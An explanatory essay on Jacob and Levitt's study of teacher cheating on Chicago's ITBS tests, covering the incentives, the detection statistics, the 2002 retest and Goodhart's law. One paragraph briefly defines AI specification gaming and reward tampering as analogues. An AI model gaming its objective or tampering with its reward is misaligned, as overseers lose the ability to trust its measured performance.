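# The Chicago teacher cheating study as a case of Goodhart's law

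## What was at stake in Chicago's school tests?

In *Rotten Apples* (2003), the economists Brian Jacob and Steven Levitt used answer sheets from Chicago's public schools to estimate that staff falsified standardised test results in at least 4 to 5 percent of elementary classrooms a year. They call this "teacher cheating", though the term also covers cheating by administrators. Levitt retold the study in the popular book *Freakonomics* (2005), and people now cite it as a case of Goodhart's law, the claim that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. How good a case it is depends a lot on who handled the answer sheets in Chicago and how much a school gained from a few extra right answers.

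### The test and who handled it

The test was the Iowa Test of Basic Skills (ITBS), a multiple-choice exam that Chicago gave every May to pupils in grades 3 to 8, roughly ages eight to fourteen. It is norm-referenced, meaning that pupils are scored relative to a national sample rather than against a list of things they ought to know. In the late 1990s Chicago was still using a comparison sample from 1988, according to The Chicago Reporter. The exam had one reading section and three mathematics sections, each with 30 to 60 questions and a time limit of 30 to 75 minutes. A pupil's raw score was the number of right answers, with no penalty for wrong ones, so guessing could not lower it. The district converted the raw score into a grade equivalent, a scale on which a typical pupil gains one unit per school year. An average sixth-grader in the eighth month of the year scores 6.8.

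Security was fairly loose. The SAT, the American college entrance exam, requires independent proctors, according to Chicago Booth's *The Cheating Curve*, but Chicago relied on each school's own staff. The booklets arrived one to two weeks before testing began, and the principal or the school's test coordinator was responsible for storing them securely. Third-grade teachers could give the exam to their own pupils, while teachers in the higher grades generally swapped classes. Afterwards, teachers or administrators "cleaned" the answer sheets by erasing stray pencil marks, removing dirt and darkening faintly marked answers. The coordinator delivered the sheets to the district's central office at the end of the testing week. Completed sheets could therefore stay in the building for days, where staff whose school stood to gain or lose by the results had a legitimate reason to go over them with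 a pencil and an eraser.

School officials acknowledged that a number of teachers kept copies of the exam every year, although the rules forbade it. The district used only three versions of the test between 1993 and 2000, for summer school and retests as well as for the May exam, so an old copy had a fair chance of being useful.

### The 1996 rules

Until 1996, ITBS scores had few consequences, and teachers and parents used them mainly to follow a child's progress. Then the district, under its chief executive Paul Vallas, made the ITBS a high-stakes test, with separate penalties for schools and pupils.

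The district put a school on probation if fewer than 15 percent of its pupils reached the national norm in ITBS reading. Mathematics scores did not count. A school that failed to improve enough on probation could face "reconstitution", in which the district would close it and dismiss or reassign all the staff. Jacob (2002), in *Accountability, Incentives and Behavior*, an earlier paper on the same reform, counted 71 elementary schools with more than 45,000 pupils on probation in 1996–97. The Chicago Reporter later gave a figure of 84. Many other schools had reason to watch the threshold, since the average share of pupils at the norm in Jacob and Levitt's sample was only about 29 percent.

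The district did not reconstitute any elementary school on probation during the years that Jacob and Levitt studied, but the threat still put pressure on staff. Jacob cites research from the time in which staff at probation schools reported being extremely worried about their jobs as early as 1997, and staff at other schools reported a strong desire to stay off the probation list.

The rule for pupils ended "social promotion", the practice of moving children up a grade whatever they had learned. Pupils in grades 3, 6 and 8 had to reach minimum ITBS scores in reading and mathematics. Those who fell short in May went to six weeks of summer school and retook the test. Those who failed again repeated the grade, except for 15-year-olds, who went to separate "transition" centres. According to Jacob, nearly half of the third-graders subject to the rule in 1997 missed the standard, as did about a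 third of the sixth- and eighth-graders. Around two-thirds of them passed in August, leaving roughly 20 percent of third-graders and 10 to 15 percent of the older pupils to repeat the year. The rule did not directly affect teachers' pay, but teachers may well have cared how many of their pupils had to attend summer school.

Both of these are bright-line rules, meaning that the consequences change sharply at a fixed threshold. A school that tests 400 readers, for example, avoids probation only if at least 60 of them reach the national norm. Score changes that don't move a pupil across the norm have no effect on probation, even if they are large gains among the weakest readers or large losses among the strongest. A school just short of 60 could therefore avoid probation with a few more right answers on the answer sheets of pupils just below the norm.

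Researchers objected to this use of the test within two years. *Study Warns Against Reliance on Testing Data* (Olson, 1998) reported that the Consortium on Chicago School Research, a federation of local groups, had warned in March 1998 that norm-referenced tests were not appropriate for rewarding or punishing schools. One problem was that some versions were harder than others for Chicago's pupils. When the Consortium gave a sample of third-graders both the 1990 and 1991 versions, the children were far more likely to do better on the 1990 one, so a school's results could shift even if nothing in the school had changed. But the Consortium accepted that the 15 percent line correctly identified the city's worst schools. This matters because Goodhart's law is only interesting for a measure that carried some information to begin with. Chicago kept the ITBS until 2006 and then replaced it with the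 Illinois state test (Education Week, 2011).

### How a school can raise its scores

Economists would call the district's position a principal-agent problem. A "principal" (here, whoever wants the work done, not the head of a school) hires an "agent" to do a job, cannot observe everything the agent does, and so ties rewards to something it can observe. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that when a job has several parts and the measure captures only some of them, strong incentives lead the agent to shift effort towards the parts that are easiest to observe. This can happen even when the agent is honest, as when a teacher drops essay-writing to drill multiple-choice reading.

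Jacob and Levitt open their paper with this idea and carry it over to cheating. A stripped-down version, simpler than anything in either paper, makes the step clear. Suppose a teacher can put effort into general teaching (*g*), into tricks and skills peculiar to the test (*t*), and into falsifying answers (*f*). The pupils' learning depends on *g*, and perhaps a little on *t*. The score depends on all three:

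$$\text{learning} = L(g, t), \qquad \text{score} = S(g, t, f)$$

A district that sees only *S* gives the same reward for each point, whichever effort produced it. Teachers will then tend to gain points in whatever way is least burdensome, given the hours it takes, the risk of getting caught and their own conscience. Conscience and risk presumably deter most teachers strongly from *f*. But raising the reward for *S* makes every way of gaining points more attractive, including *f*, and nothing in the reward itself favours *g*.

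In practice there are many more than three options, and the boundaries between them are unclear. The most honest are teaching better and getting children to try harder on the day of the test. Jacob thought Chicago pupils were trying harder after 1996, because the reading gains were largest on questions near the end of the exam, where tired pupils had perhaps been giving up. Teaching to the test comes next. The mathematics gains he measured were largest in computation and number concepts, which the ITBS emphasises, and there was little if any improvement in estimation, data interpretation or problems with several steps. A child who gets better at computation has still learned something, so whether this is bad depends on how much one values computation.

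A school can also change whose scores count or which children get help. Jacob found that after the reform, Chicago's schools placed more pupils in special education, which exempted most of them from standard testing and reporting, and held back more children in grades where the promotion rule did not apply. Scores in science and social studies, which carried no penalties, grew more slowly than those in reading and mathematics. Anthony Bryk, the director of the Consortium, complained to The Chicago Reporter of "educational triage", in which schools concentrate on children close to the norm and ignore the rest. In the same article, an observer described a school that reassigned its Reading Recovery tutors from the weakest readers, whom the programme exists to serve, to children just below the norm. Jacob and Levitt also cite research on other methods, such as feeding pupils more calories on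 test days and suspending disruptive pupils during the testing period.

Some practices were borderline. In many Chicago classrooms, almost every answer sheet ended in a long run of the same letter, apparently because a teacher had filled in the blanks or told the children to. There was no penalty for guessing, so this could only help the children's scores. Jacob and Levitt thought many people would call it unethical, but they left it out of their estimate, partly because a teacher could defend it as ordinary test-taking advice. They also saw it as different in kind from changing a child's wrong answer to the right one.

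Teachers are clearly cheating when they allow extra time, teach the actual questions from a copy obtained beforehand, give out answers during the exam, or alter the answer sheets afterwards. In the last two cases, the score may rise without the child having learned anything.

### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

Jacob and Levitt don't cite Goodhart or Campbell. Readers connected their study to Goodhart's law and Campbell's law, which people often treat as one law.

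At a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in 1975, the British economist Charles Goodhart gave a paper on the then new practice of setting targets for the money supply. He suggested that any regularity found in the statistics "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". He has called this a "throwaway remark", according to Radix UK's *Goodhart’s Law and the multiple covid cock-ups*. The worry was fairly technical. A central bank notices that two quantities move together and starts to control the first to steer the second, but then the link between them disappears.

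The best-known version came two decades later from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, in *‘Improving ratings’*, a 1997 paper on audit in British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Strathern took the idea from the accounting scholar Keith Hoskin, who had already turned Goodhart's remark into a general maxim. FORRT's *Goodhart’s Law*, a glossary entry for researchers, records that she was discussing examination performance, which is closer to the Chicago case than Goodhart's own context was. She argued that the more people expect a certain exam result, the worse the exam becomes at telling candidates apart. Her sentence is also much stronger than Goodhart's, because it replaces "tend to collapse" with "ceases" and doesn't mention a statistical relationship. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, remark that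 people have applied the law so broadly that its meaning may now be ambiguous.

Manheim and Garrabrant also note that Campbell's law arguably came before Goodhart's. Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who worked on how to evaluate social programmes, held that the more decisions depend on a quantitative social indicator, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more it will distort the process it is meant to monitor. Campbell was therefore claiming that the more decisions depend on test scores, the more both the scores and the schooling suffer.

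Campbell also discussed school tests specifically. In 1976 he wrote that achievement tests may be valuable indicators under normal teaching aimed at general competence. But when scores become the goal of teaching, "they both lose their value as indicators of educational status" and distort education. His main example was an experiment in Texarkana that paid private contractors according to pupils' gains on an achievement test. The contractors taught the answers to particular questions from the final test. When this was discovered, they argued that higher scores on that test were the agreed goal.

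Artificial intelligence researchers call what the contractors did specification gaming. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines it as behaviour that satisfies the literal statement of an objective without achieving what its designer intended. One of its examples is a student who copies someone else's homework to get a good mark. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes exploiting a badly written reward from reward tampering, which is raising a reward by interfering with the process that records or computes it.

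### Cheating before 1996

Cheating in Chicago's schools predated Vallas's rules. In the mid-1980s Carol Perlman, of the Chicago public schools, investigated 23 schools suspected of cheating. Some had unusually many erasures or strange patterns of score increases, and some had ordered far more blank ITBS answer sheets than they needed. Others were identified through tips to the district's research office. Perlman added 17 comparison schools, and students at all 40 took a second form of the test under tighter control. Students at the suspect schools did much worse on it than those at the comparison schools.

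Perlman reported this in 1985, more than a decade before probation, so the 1996 rules can at most have added to cheating that was already going on. Perlman chose the 23 schools because there were already grounds for suspicion, so they can't be used to estimate a citywide rate.

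## How can answer sheets reveal a cheating teacher?

Jacob and Levitt searched the district's existing records for signs of cheating so they could estimate its rate across the whole city, including in schools nobody had accused.

### The records

Jacob and Levitt had the answer that each pupil in grades 3 to 7 gave to each question from 1993 to 2000, along with each child's classroom, background and scores in other years. After exclusions, each grade had about 20,000 pupils in about 1,000 classrooms each year. This gave them more than 40,000 classroom-years, with four tests in each. Their method requires scores from the year before and the year after, so they excluded any child who missed either test. They also excluded eighth-graders, because ninth-graders don't take the ITBS. Finally, they dropped classes with fewer than ten eligible pupils, because a pattern in such a small group would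 mean little.

Jacob and Levitt did not have the answer sheets themselves, so they had no record of erasures, which can be evidence of tampering. At Stratfield, an award-winning elementary school in Connecticut, the testing company found in 1996 that the erasure rate was up to five times that of other schools in the district, and that 89 percent of the erasures changed a wrong answer to a right one. Without such evidence, Jacob and Levitt could not tell whether someone had altered the sheets, given out answers during the exam or taught the questions beforehand. The data didn't identify teachers either, so the method can only identify suspicious classrooms, and someone else has to find out who was responsible.

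In their 2002 working paper, Jacob and Levitt printed the complete answers of two classrooms that took the same 44-question test. In one classroom, 15 of the 23 pupils gave the same answers to questions 28 to 36, six of them right and three wrong. Few children in the other classroom got these hard questions right, yet five of the 15 pupils left every later question blank. The class average rose from 4.1 to 5.8 grade equivalents, in a year when the average gain across the district was 0.9, then fell to 5.5 the next year. The few pupils who did not share the nine answers had ordinary gains.

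In the other classroom, by contrast, the most unusual block was six consecutive answers that two pupils shared, and the average rose from 4.2 to 5.1 to 6.0.

### Scores that jump and fall back

The method turns each of these two oddities, the scores and the answers, into a number. For the scores, Jacob and Levitt ranked every classroom's average gain against all others in the same grade, subject and year, from 0 for the smallest to 1 for the largest. They then ranked the gain that the same pupils made the next year, whichever classrooms they had moved to, and combined the two:

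$$\text{SCORE} = (\text{rank of this year's gain})^2 + (1 - \text{rank of next year's gain})^2$$

Suppose a class's gain ranks at 0.98 this year and the same pupils' gain ranks at 0.05 the next. SCORE is then 0.98² + (1 − 0.05)², or about 1.86, close to the maximum of 2. A good teacher might also produce a 0.98, but children who have really learned something should keep much of it. If their next gain is average, at rank 0.50, SCORE is only 0.98² + (1 − 0.50)², or about 1.21. Squaring gives extra weight to extreme ranks.

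This formula is fairly crude, but Jacob and Levitt got similar results when they predicted each child's gain from past scores and background, and when they used fixed thresholds such as a gain of 1.5 grade equivalents.

A high SCORE is weak evidence by itself. Horn, who adapted the method to Hungarian tests in *Catching Cheaters in Hungary*, points out that scores can also swing because the teacher or classroom conditions changed. Cheating may also cause no swing if it only makes up for what would have been a bad year.

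### Answers that don't look like the children's own

To judge whether a set of answers is suspicious, one needs some idea of what the children would have put down unaided. Jacob and Levitt estimated this with a multinomial logit, a standard statistical model for choices among several options. For each question, the model gives the probability that pupil *s* chooses answer *j* out of A, B, C and D:

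$$\Pr(Y_s = j) = \frac{e^{\beta_j x_s}}{\sum_{k} e^{\beta_k x_s}}$$

Here *x* stands for the pupil's past and future scores in reading and mathematics, along with other characteristics such as race, sex and eligibility for free lunches. The coefficients β come from how other pupils in the same grade and year answered that question. The model includes future scores partly to protect good teachers from suspicion. If a child's knowledge lasts, the next year's score will also be high, and the model will give this year's right answers a higher probability.

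Three of the four measures of suspicious answers use these predictions. One is based on the least likely block of identical answers in a class. For every run of three to seven consecutive questions, Jacob and Levitt multiplied together the probabilities of a pupil's answers, then multiplied the results for all pupils in the class who gave those same answers. They kept the smallest product, adjusting for large classes and long tests because these offer more blocks to search.

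For example, suppose 15 pupils in a weak class all get the same five hard questions right, and each pupil had a 0.3 chance on each question under the model. The probability of that block of identical answers is 0.3⁷⁵, or about 10⁻³⁹. If ten bright pupils all get five easy questions right, with a 0.9 chance on each, the probability is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.005, which is unremarkable in a search over so many blocks.

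The figure of 10⁻³⁹ should not be taken literally, because multiplying the probabilities assumes that each answer is independent of the others once the model has accounted for background. This is surely false, since children in the same room have had the same lessons, and several questions may concern the same reading passage. But Jacob and Levitt used the number only to rank classrooms. If the assumption understates the probability of every classroom's block by about the same degree, the ranking stays the same. The ranking goes wrong only if children's answers are naturally more alike in some classrooms than in others.

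The block measure suits the laziest kind of cheating, in which someone fills in the same stretch of answers on sheet after sheet. A more careful cheat would skip around, so another measure captures agreement across the whole test. For each pupil and question, the answer the pupil chose gets a residual of one minus its predicted probability, and each of the other three answers gets zero minus its probability. Jacob and Levitt added up the residuals for each answer across the class, squared the four totals, summed them and divided by the number of pupils:

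$$v_i = \frac{\sum_j \left(\sum_s e_{jis}\right)^2}{n}$$

Suppose the model gives each of 20 pupils a 0.25 chance of choosing each answer on question *i*, which means they are guessing. If five pupils choose each letter, all the totals are zero, and so is *v*. If all 20 choose B, the total for B is 15 and the other three are −5 each, so *v* is (225 + 75)/20, or 15. Independent guessing would give about 0.75 on average. On an easy question, where each pupil has a predicted 0.95 chance of choosing the right answer, *v* would be below 0.1 if all 20 chose it, because that result is close to the prediction. The agreement measure is the average of *v* over all the questions.

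An honest class might also score high on this measure, for example if its teacher concentrated on certain topics. Jacob and Levitt therefore also used the variance of *v* from question to question. If someone changes the answers to a handful of questions, agreement will be extreme on those questions and ordinary on the rest.

All three of these measures ignore whether the answers are right, as Horn notes. Shared wrong answers can also be evidence of cheating, even though the point of cheating is to get answers right. *Catching Cheating Students*, a later paper by Levitt and Ming-Jen Lin on students who copy from each other, found that matching wrong answers were a stronger sign of cheating than matching right ones. The suspect classroom in Chicago had three matching wrong answers in its block, perhaps because whoever supplied them didn't know the right ones.

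The last measure does depend on right and wrong. Its purpose is to find children who get hard questions right while missing easy ones, and it compares each pupil with all others who had the same total score on the same test. If *q* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *q̄* is the share of those other pupils who got question *i* right, then the pupil's oddity is

$$Z_s = \sum_i (q_{is} - \bar{q}_i)^2$$

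Suppose a test has two questions, and among pupils with one right answer, 90 percent got the easy question and 10 percent got the hard one. A pupil who got only the easy one has a *Z* of 0.1² + 0.1², or 0.02, and a pupil who got only the hard one has a *Z* of 0.9² + 0.9², or 1.62. From each pupil's *Z*, Jacob and Levitt subtracted the average for pupils with the same total score, then added up the differences across the class.

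This measure needs no scores from other years, so it is the easiest to use elsewhere. Gustafsson and Nuga Deliwe (2017), in *Rotten apples or just apples and pears?*, adapted it to an international test in southern and eastern Africa. They caution that no exact line separates cheating from innocent "exceptional specialisation", as when a class has studied something that most classes skip.

Finally, Jacob and Levitt ranked each classroom on the four measures and added up the squared percentile ranks to get a single score, ANSWERS, with a maximum of 4. The suspect classroom was at about the 99th percentile on every measure, so it scored roughly 3.9. The ordinary classroom was at the 43rd, 49th, 32nd and 17th percentiles, so it scored less than 0.6. Jacob and Levitt had no strong reason for weighting the four measures equally, and they later checked that choice against the results of a retest.

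### From suspicious classrooms to a cheating rate

Some honest classrooms will have a high SCORE or a high ANSWERS by chance, and a few will have both. Any cutoff for "high" is also arbitrary. So Jacob and Levitt estimated how many classrooms would be above the cutoff if nobody cheated, and attributed the excess over that estimate to cheating.

This requires three assumptions. The first is that cheating makes a class more likely to have both large score swings and suspicious answers. The second is that classrooms with cheating would have looked like the rest without it. The third is that, among honest classrooms, SCORE and ANSWERS are related in the same way at the top of the range as lower down.

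The main evidence is a graph. Jacob and Levitt sorted the classrooms by ANSWERS into 200 equal groups and plotted the share of each group whose SCORE was in the top 5 percent. The line is nearly flat from the least suspicious group up to about the 75th percentile. In the working paper, the share rises only from 2.3 percent in the lowest quarter to 3.8 percent in the third. *Catching Cheating Teachers*, a companion paper, uses a subset of the data in Jacob and Levitt (2002), and its line stays flat to about the 90th percentile. After that, both lines rise sharply. If honest classrooms would have continued along the flat line, the area between that line and the spike represents cheating. *To Catch a Cheat*, Jacob and Levitt's popular summary in Education Next, calls the classrooms in that area "extra."

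The arithmetic in the working paper is simple:

$$\hat{N}_{\text{cheat}} = N_{\text{both}} - N \times S \times A$$

*N* is the number of classrooms, and *N*<sub>both</sub> is the number above both cutoffs. *S* and *A* are the shares of honest classrooms expected to exceed the SCORE and ANSWERS cutoffs, respectively. Jacob and Levitt estimated *S* from classrooms between the 50th and 75th percentiles on ANSWERS, where there should be few cheaters, and *A* from the same band on SCORE. With both cutoffs at the 95th percentile, *S* is 3.8 percent and *A* is 2.6 percent, so about one classroom in 1,000 should exceed both by chance. The estimated excess over that number is about 11 in 1,000.

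Jacob and Levitt estimated that cheating occurred in 1.1 to 2.1 percent of classrooms on any one test, depending on the cutoffs, which ranged from the 80th to the 95th percentile. They estimated that 3.4 to 5.6 percent of classrooms, or roughly 200 a year, had cheating on at least one of the year's four tests. This is less than four times the rate for a single test because cheating seems to have occurred on several tests in many classrooms.

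The rates varied by grade and subject. At the strictest cutoffs, the rate in reading was 2.4 percent in third grade, where teachers could test their own pupils, and 0.6 percent in seventh. In grades 4 to 7, the rate was lowest on the second mathematics section. Jacob and Levitt suggest that this section was harder to alter quickly because it was in the middle of the answer sheet.

With cutoffs at the 80th percentile, the same formula gives about 26 classrooms in 1,000 that exceed both by chance and 21 that exceed both because of cheating, so a classroom above both would be more likely innocent than guilty. With cutoffs at the 95th percentile, about 11 in 12 of the classrooms above both would be guilty. The looser cutoffs may be fine for estimating how many classrooms cheated, but it would be reckless to use them to accuse anyone.

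The weakest of the three assumptions is probably the one about honest classrooms at the top of the range, because nobody can observe those classrooms separately. Jacob and Levitt acknowledge that if large score swings and suspicious answers are more strongly correlated there for innocent reasons, the method will count some honest classrooms as cheating and the estimate will be too high.

Another, more specific reason to expect such a link is that SCORE and the model that predicts pupils' answers both use pupils' scores from the years before and after. If an honest class has one unusually good week, its pupils will give more right answers than the model predicts, which will look like unexpected agreement, and SCORE will rise too. The measure that compares pupils with the same total avoids this problem, but the other three probably don't.

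How much this matters depends on the cutoffs. To explain the whole excess, honest classrooms would have to exceed both cutoffs about 12 times as often as projected at the 95th percentile, but less than twice as often at the 80th. The estimate could also be too low, because some cheating classrooms will have gone undetected and fallen in the middle band used as the honest baseline, making that baseline too high.

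### Invented classrooms and invented cheats

To test the method on data for which they knew the answer, Jacob and Levitt first assigned pupils at random to imaginary classrooms and ran the same calculations. The estimated rate of cheating came out slightly below zero, so the method does not find cheating in just any data. But pupils in an imaginary classroom didn't have the same teacher or a good week together, so the test can't rule out innocent causes that affect a whole class at once.

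One such cause is a teacher spending months on one skill, such as fractions. If that explained the results, the questions with the most agreement in suspect classrooms would tend to test the same skill. In the first mathematics section, which tests seven skills, the three questions with the most agreement covered 2.4 skills on average, with little difference between suspect classrooms and others. Reading is harder to check because the questions on a passage are usually printed together, and a cheating teacher may well change answers to the whole set.

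They then altered real answers from fifth-grade reading in 1993, when there was little reason to cheat, one classroom at a time. They imitated a crude cheat, who corrects a block of consecutive answers, and a careful one, who corrects scattered answers. They also imitated a good teacher, whose pupils improve on the easiest questions they had been getting wrong and keep 80 percent of the gain the next year. These are some of the percentages of classrooms that exceeded both 95th percentile cutoffs:

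| Answers changed per pupil | Share of class | Crude cheat | Careful cheat | Good teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25% | 4.0 | 2.3 | 0.8 |
| 6 | 50% | 54.0 | 33.8 | 2.6 |
| 6 | 100% | 87.3 | 86.1 | 17.0 |
| 9 | 100% | 89.5 | 91.4 | 37.5 |

The method is poor at catching moderate cheating. It finds only 4 percent of crude cheats who change three answers for a quarter of the class, and under 60 percent of those who change six for half the class. Test scores are so volatile that many of these classes don't stand out even with the extra points. This is the main reason Jacob and Levitt call their estimate a minimum. Nobody knows the real mix of cheating, but if every cheat were a crude one who changed six answers for half the class, the true rate would be nearly twice what the method finds at these cutoffs.

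Good teachers are fairly safe by comparison. One who raises half the class by six questions, which lifts the class average by more than half a grade equivalent, gets flagged only 2 to 3 percent of the time. The risk becomes serious for an outstanding teacher whose pupils all gain nine questions, but only about one classroom in 1,000 improves that much, so such cases can hardly affect the citywide rate. For disciplinary cases, Jacob and Levitt suggested flagging only classes that lose most or all of their gain the following year. That would miss more cheats and mean waiting a year. When the district looked for cheats in 2002, it retested their pupils within weeks instead.

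## Was it really cheating, and did higher stakes cause it?

In spring 2002 Arne Duncan, the new chief executive of Chicago's schools, invited Jacob and Levitt to help choose which classrooms to retest. The district already retested about 100 a year to check quality. Three to four weeks after the main exam, trained staff from its accountability office gave the pupils a different version of the ITBS and closely guarded the answer sheets. If Jacob and Levitt's method detects cheating, the classes it flags should do much worse on the retest, while honest classes with big gains should keep them.

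### The 2002 retest

The budget allowed retests in at most 120 classrooms, and the district retested 117. Jacob and Levitt couldn't yet know how the pupils would do in 2003, so they chose classrooms by the size of the 2002 gain and how suspicious the answers were.

The district retested the 51 classes most likely to have cheated, which generally had both large gains and suspicious answers. It also retested 21 classes with suspicious answers but ordinary gains, where a weak teacher might have cheated to hide how little the pupils had learned, and four classes that had been reported in anonymous tips but would not have qualified on the statistics. For comparison, it retested 17 classes with unremarkable answers and large gains, which Jacob and Levitt attributed to good teaching, and 24 classes picked at random from the rest.

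| Group | Reading gain, official | Reading gain, retest | Maths gain, official | Maths gain, retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likely cheaters | 28.8 | 12.6 | 30.0 | 19.3 |
| Suspected weak teachers | 16.6 | 7.8 | 17.3 | 6.8 |
| Anonymous tips | 26.2 | 19.4 | – | – |
| Good teachers | 20.6 | 21.1 | 28.8 | 25.5 |
| Random classes (subjects combined) | 14.5 | 12.2 | 14.5 | 12.2 |

Gains are measured from spring 2001 in standard score units, and a typical pupil gains about 15 units a year. On the official reading test, the likely cheaters' pupils gained 8.2 units more than the good teachers' pupils, or more than half a year's progress. On the retest, the likely cheaters' pupils gained 8.5 units less than the good teachers' pupils. A district that based bonuses on the official gains would have paid the likely cheaters more than the good teachers.

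These averages don't come from a few extreme classes. The worst fall in reading among the good teachers' classes was 7 units. More than 80 percent of the likely cheaters' classes fell further than that, and one fell by 54 units.

Low effort on the retest might explain two or three of the 16.2 units that the likely cheaters' classes lost in reading, unless children in those classes were for some reason much quicker to give up. The staff who gave the retest told pupils that it would not affect them in any way, and Philip Hansen, the district's chief accountability officer, had told The Chicago Reporter in 2001 that pupils rarely did as well on retests. Some got nervous or angry when strangers came to test them. But the good teachers' pupils also knew that the retest didn't count, and their reading scores rose by 0.5 units, while the randomly chosen classes lost 2.3.

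Luck is harder to rule out. A class picked for its huge gain probably had a good day, and its scores will tend to fall back even if everyone was honest. The good teachers' reading classes are an imperfect control for this because their gains were smaller. Maths provides a better comparison because the two groups had nearly the same official gain, and the likely cheaters' classes then lost 10.7 units while the good teachers' classes lost 3.3. The classes of weak teachers suspected of cheating had no unusual gains, yet they lost 8.8 units in reading and 10.5 in maths. Jacob and Levitt also estimated that each extra unit of official gain was associated with about 0.2 units of extra loss on the retest. At that rate, the likely cheaters' bigger gains in reading account for less than 2 units of their fall.

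In other respects the maths results are less clear than the reading results. Even on the retest, the likely cheaters' maths gain was above the citywide average of 16.9. This is partly because the district retested these classes on all three maths sections, even if only one had looked suspicious. But the maths results are still less clear than those in reading when only the suspicious sections are counted. Jacob and Levitt also suspected that by choosing classes with large gains they had included some whose gains were real. A few of the 51 were therefore probably innocent, at least in maths.

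Close supervision would also have stopped pupils from copying each other. Jacob and Levitt checked for this in the earlier data and found that pupils with suspicious answers in one year were no more likely to have them in other years. But a classroom that the method flagged in one year was 9.6 percentage points more likely to be flagged in the same subject the next year, when it would normally have different pupils, and the usual rate was only 1.1 percent. A class flagged on three tests was also about 63 percentage points more likely to be flagged on the fourth. An innocent cause that affects a whole class, such as an unusually good week, could explain some of this clustering across subjects, but it's harder to see how it would recur a year later with different pupils.

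All this is strong evidence that the scores of the most suspicious classes were false. The retest is much weaker evidence for the citywide rate of 4 to 5 percent. Each of the 24 random classes took one test, so if 1 or 2 percent of tests involve cheating, the expected number of cases among them is less than one.

### Which warning signs held up

Jacob and Levitt also used the retest to check their four equally weighted measures of suspicious answers, comparing each with how far scores fell. Holding the other measures constant, a class in the top 1 percent for getting hard questions right and easy ones wrong lost an extra 9.6 units. The extra loss was 5.3 units for general agreement across the test and 3.0 for blocks of identical answers, though the 3.0 figure was on the edge of statistical significance. Uneven agreement from question to question barely predicted the fall.

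It is a little surprising that the blocks did so badly, because they make the suspect classroom's printed answers look so convincing. Jacob and Levitt don't explain why. Perhaps honest children who have had the same lessons sometimes produce a block too, whereas they have less reason to miss easy questions and get hard ones right. The result also eases the worry that the method mistakes a good week for cheating, since the measure that worked best avoids this problem.

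Score losses were concentrated in classes with the most extreme answers. Classes in the top 1 percent on all four measures lost 21.1 units more than classes below the 90th percentile on all of them, and classes in the top 1 percent on three lost 11.3. Since the district had mostly retested classes with extreme answers, the same weights might not work well on ordinary classes.

### What happened to the teachers

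In 29 classrooms, scores fell by more than a full grade equivalent on average. District staff then checked the answer sheets from these classrooms for erasures and visited the schools.

Until then, Chicago teachers who cheated had run little risk of punishment. The district's chief attorney, Marilyn Johnson, told The Chicago Reporter in 2001 that she could recall only two incidents that had led to discipline, both over lapses in test security. Proving cheating usually took an eyewitness. That year the district was trying to dismiss two teachers for cheating on the ITBS, the first such attempt she could remember.

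Accounts of what followed the 2002 retest differ. In late 2002 The Chicago Reporter wrote that the district had investigated 14 schools so far. Six teachers and one aide at four of the schools faced dismissal, principals at three were to receive reprimands, two schools had been cleared, and five investigations were still open. The Chicago Maroon, the University of Chicago's student newspaper, reported that the same six teachers had already been fired. Chicago Booth later mentioned "some dismissals" without giving a number, and Jacob and Levitt's early 2004 article in Education Next described the investigations as unfinished. Six is therefore best read as the number of teachers the district was trying to dismiss in 2002, not as a final count.

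The same Education Next article reported that cheating seemed to have declined in 2003, based on a preliminary analysis. If so, the risk of getting caught probably contributed, since the rewards for high scores remained.

### Did the 1996 rules cause it?

To test whether the new penalties led to more cheating, Jacob and Levitt ran regressions on more than 160,000 results, each covering one class on one test in one year. The outcome was whether the class exceeded the 95th percentile on both SCORE and ANSWERS. The regressions included separate variables for probation and the end of social promotion.

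The average effects are small. In the simplest version of the analysis, the estimated increase in the rate of cheating is 0.11 percentage points for the promotion rule (standard error 0.13) and 0.20 for probation (standard error 0.14). Neither is statistically distinguishable from zero. The estimates become significant, at 0.23 and 0.29 points, only when Jacob and Levitt add an effect for every school in every year, which removes the influence of anything that affected a whole school that year.

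The clearer result is that the rise was concentrated in classes with low previous scores. Jacob and Levitt let each policy's effect vary with the class's past achievement:

$$\text{effect} = b_{\text{policy}} + b_{\text{interaction}} \times \text{achievement}$$

For a class one standard deviation below the mean, achievement is −0.661. The coefficients in their table then give

$$\text{promotion: } 0.0011 + (-0.0049)(-0.661) \approx 0.0043$$

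$$\text{probation: } 0.0019 + (-0.0070)(-0.661) \approx 0.0065$$

The table implies increases of 0.43 percentage points for the promotion rule and 0.65 for probation, but the article's text reverses the two figures. This looks like a simple slip, but Education Next repeats the order, giving increases of 29 percent for probation and 43 percent for promotion. The table implies that teachers cared more about the threat to their school than about their pupils having to repeat a grade, but anyone who relies on the text will conclude the opposite.

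The table is consistent with a draft of the research that The Chicago Reporter described in 2001. In that draft, cheating on the reading test rose by 75 percent in the first spring after probation began, nearly all of it in the bottom third of schools. Cheating in maths, which didn't count towards probation, did not increase. The promotion rule had only a slight effect, which surprised Levitt.

This contrast between reading and maths is the best reason to think the rules caused some of the cheating. The published regressions seem to use it too. Their probation variable averages 0.127, which is about what we would expect if it applied only to reading, which is one test in four, and only in the last four of the eight years. If so, the regressions compare two subjects in the same schools, and a general decline in honesty after 1996 wouldn't produce the result.

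The promotion estimate is less reliable. Pupils needed to pass in grades 3 and 6 but not in grades 4 and 7. If weak pupils tried harder in grades 3 and 6, their scores would rise and then fall without any cheating, which is half of what the method uses to detect cheating. Both estimates also have a problem because the cutoffs are relative. Exactly 5 percent of classes exceed each cutoff every year, so if more weak classes cheat, they push other classes below it. The table implies that cheating fell by 0.2 to 0.3 points in classes one standard deviation above the mean. Jacob and Levitt treat this as no significant change, but some of the gap between weak and strong classes may come from the ranking itself.

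Multiplying each policy's average effect by the share of tests it covered gives a rough estimate that the two policies together account for about 9 to 16 percent of the flagged tests after 1996. This could be too low if teachers who started cheating in reading also cheated in maths, since maths is the comparison. Even so, the estimates suggest that most of the cheating would have happened without the policies. Jacob and Levitt's summary, that cheating responded strongly to fairly minor changes in incentives, is reasonable for the weakest classes but too strong for the district as a whole.

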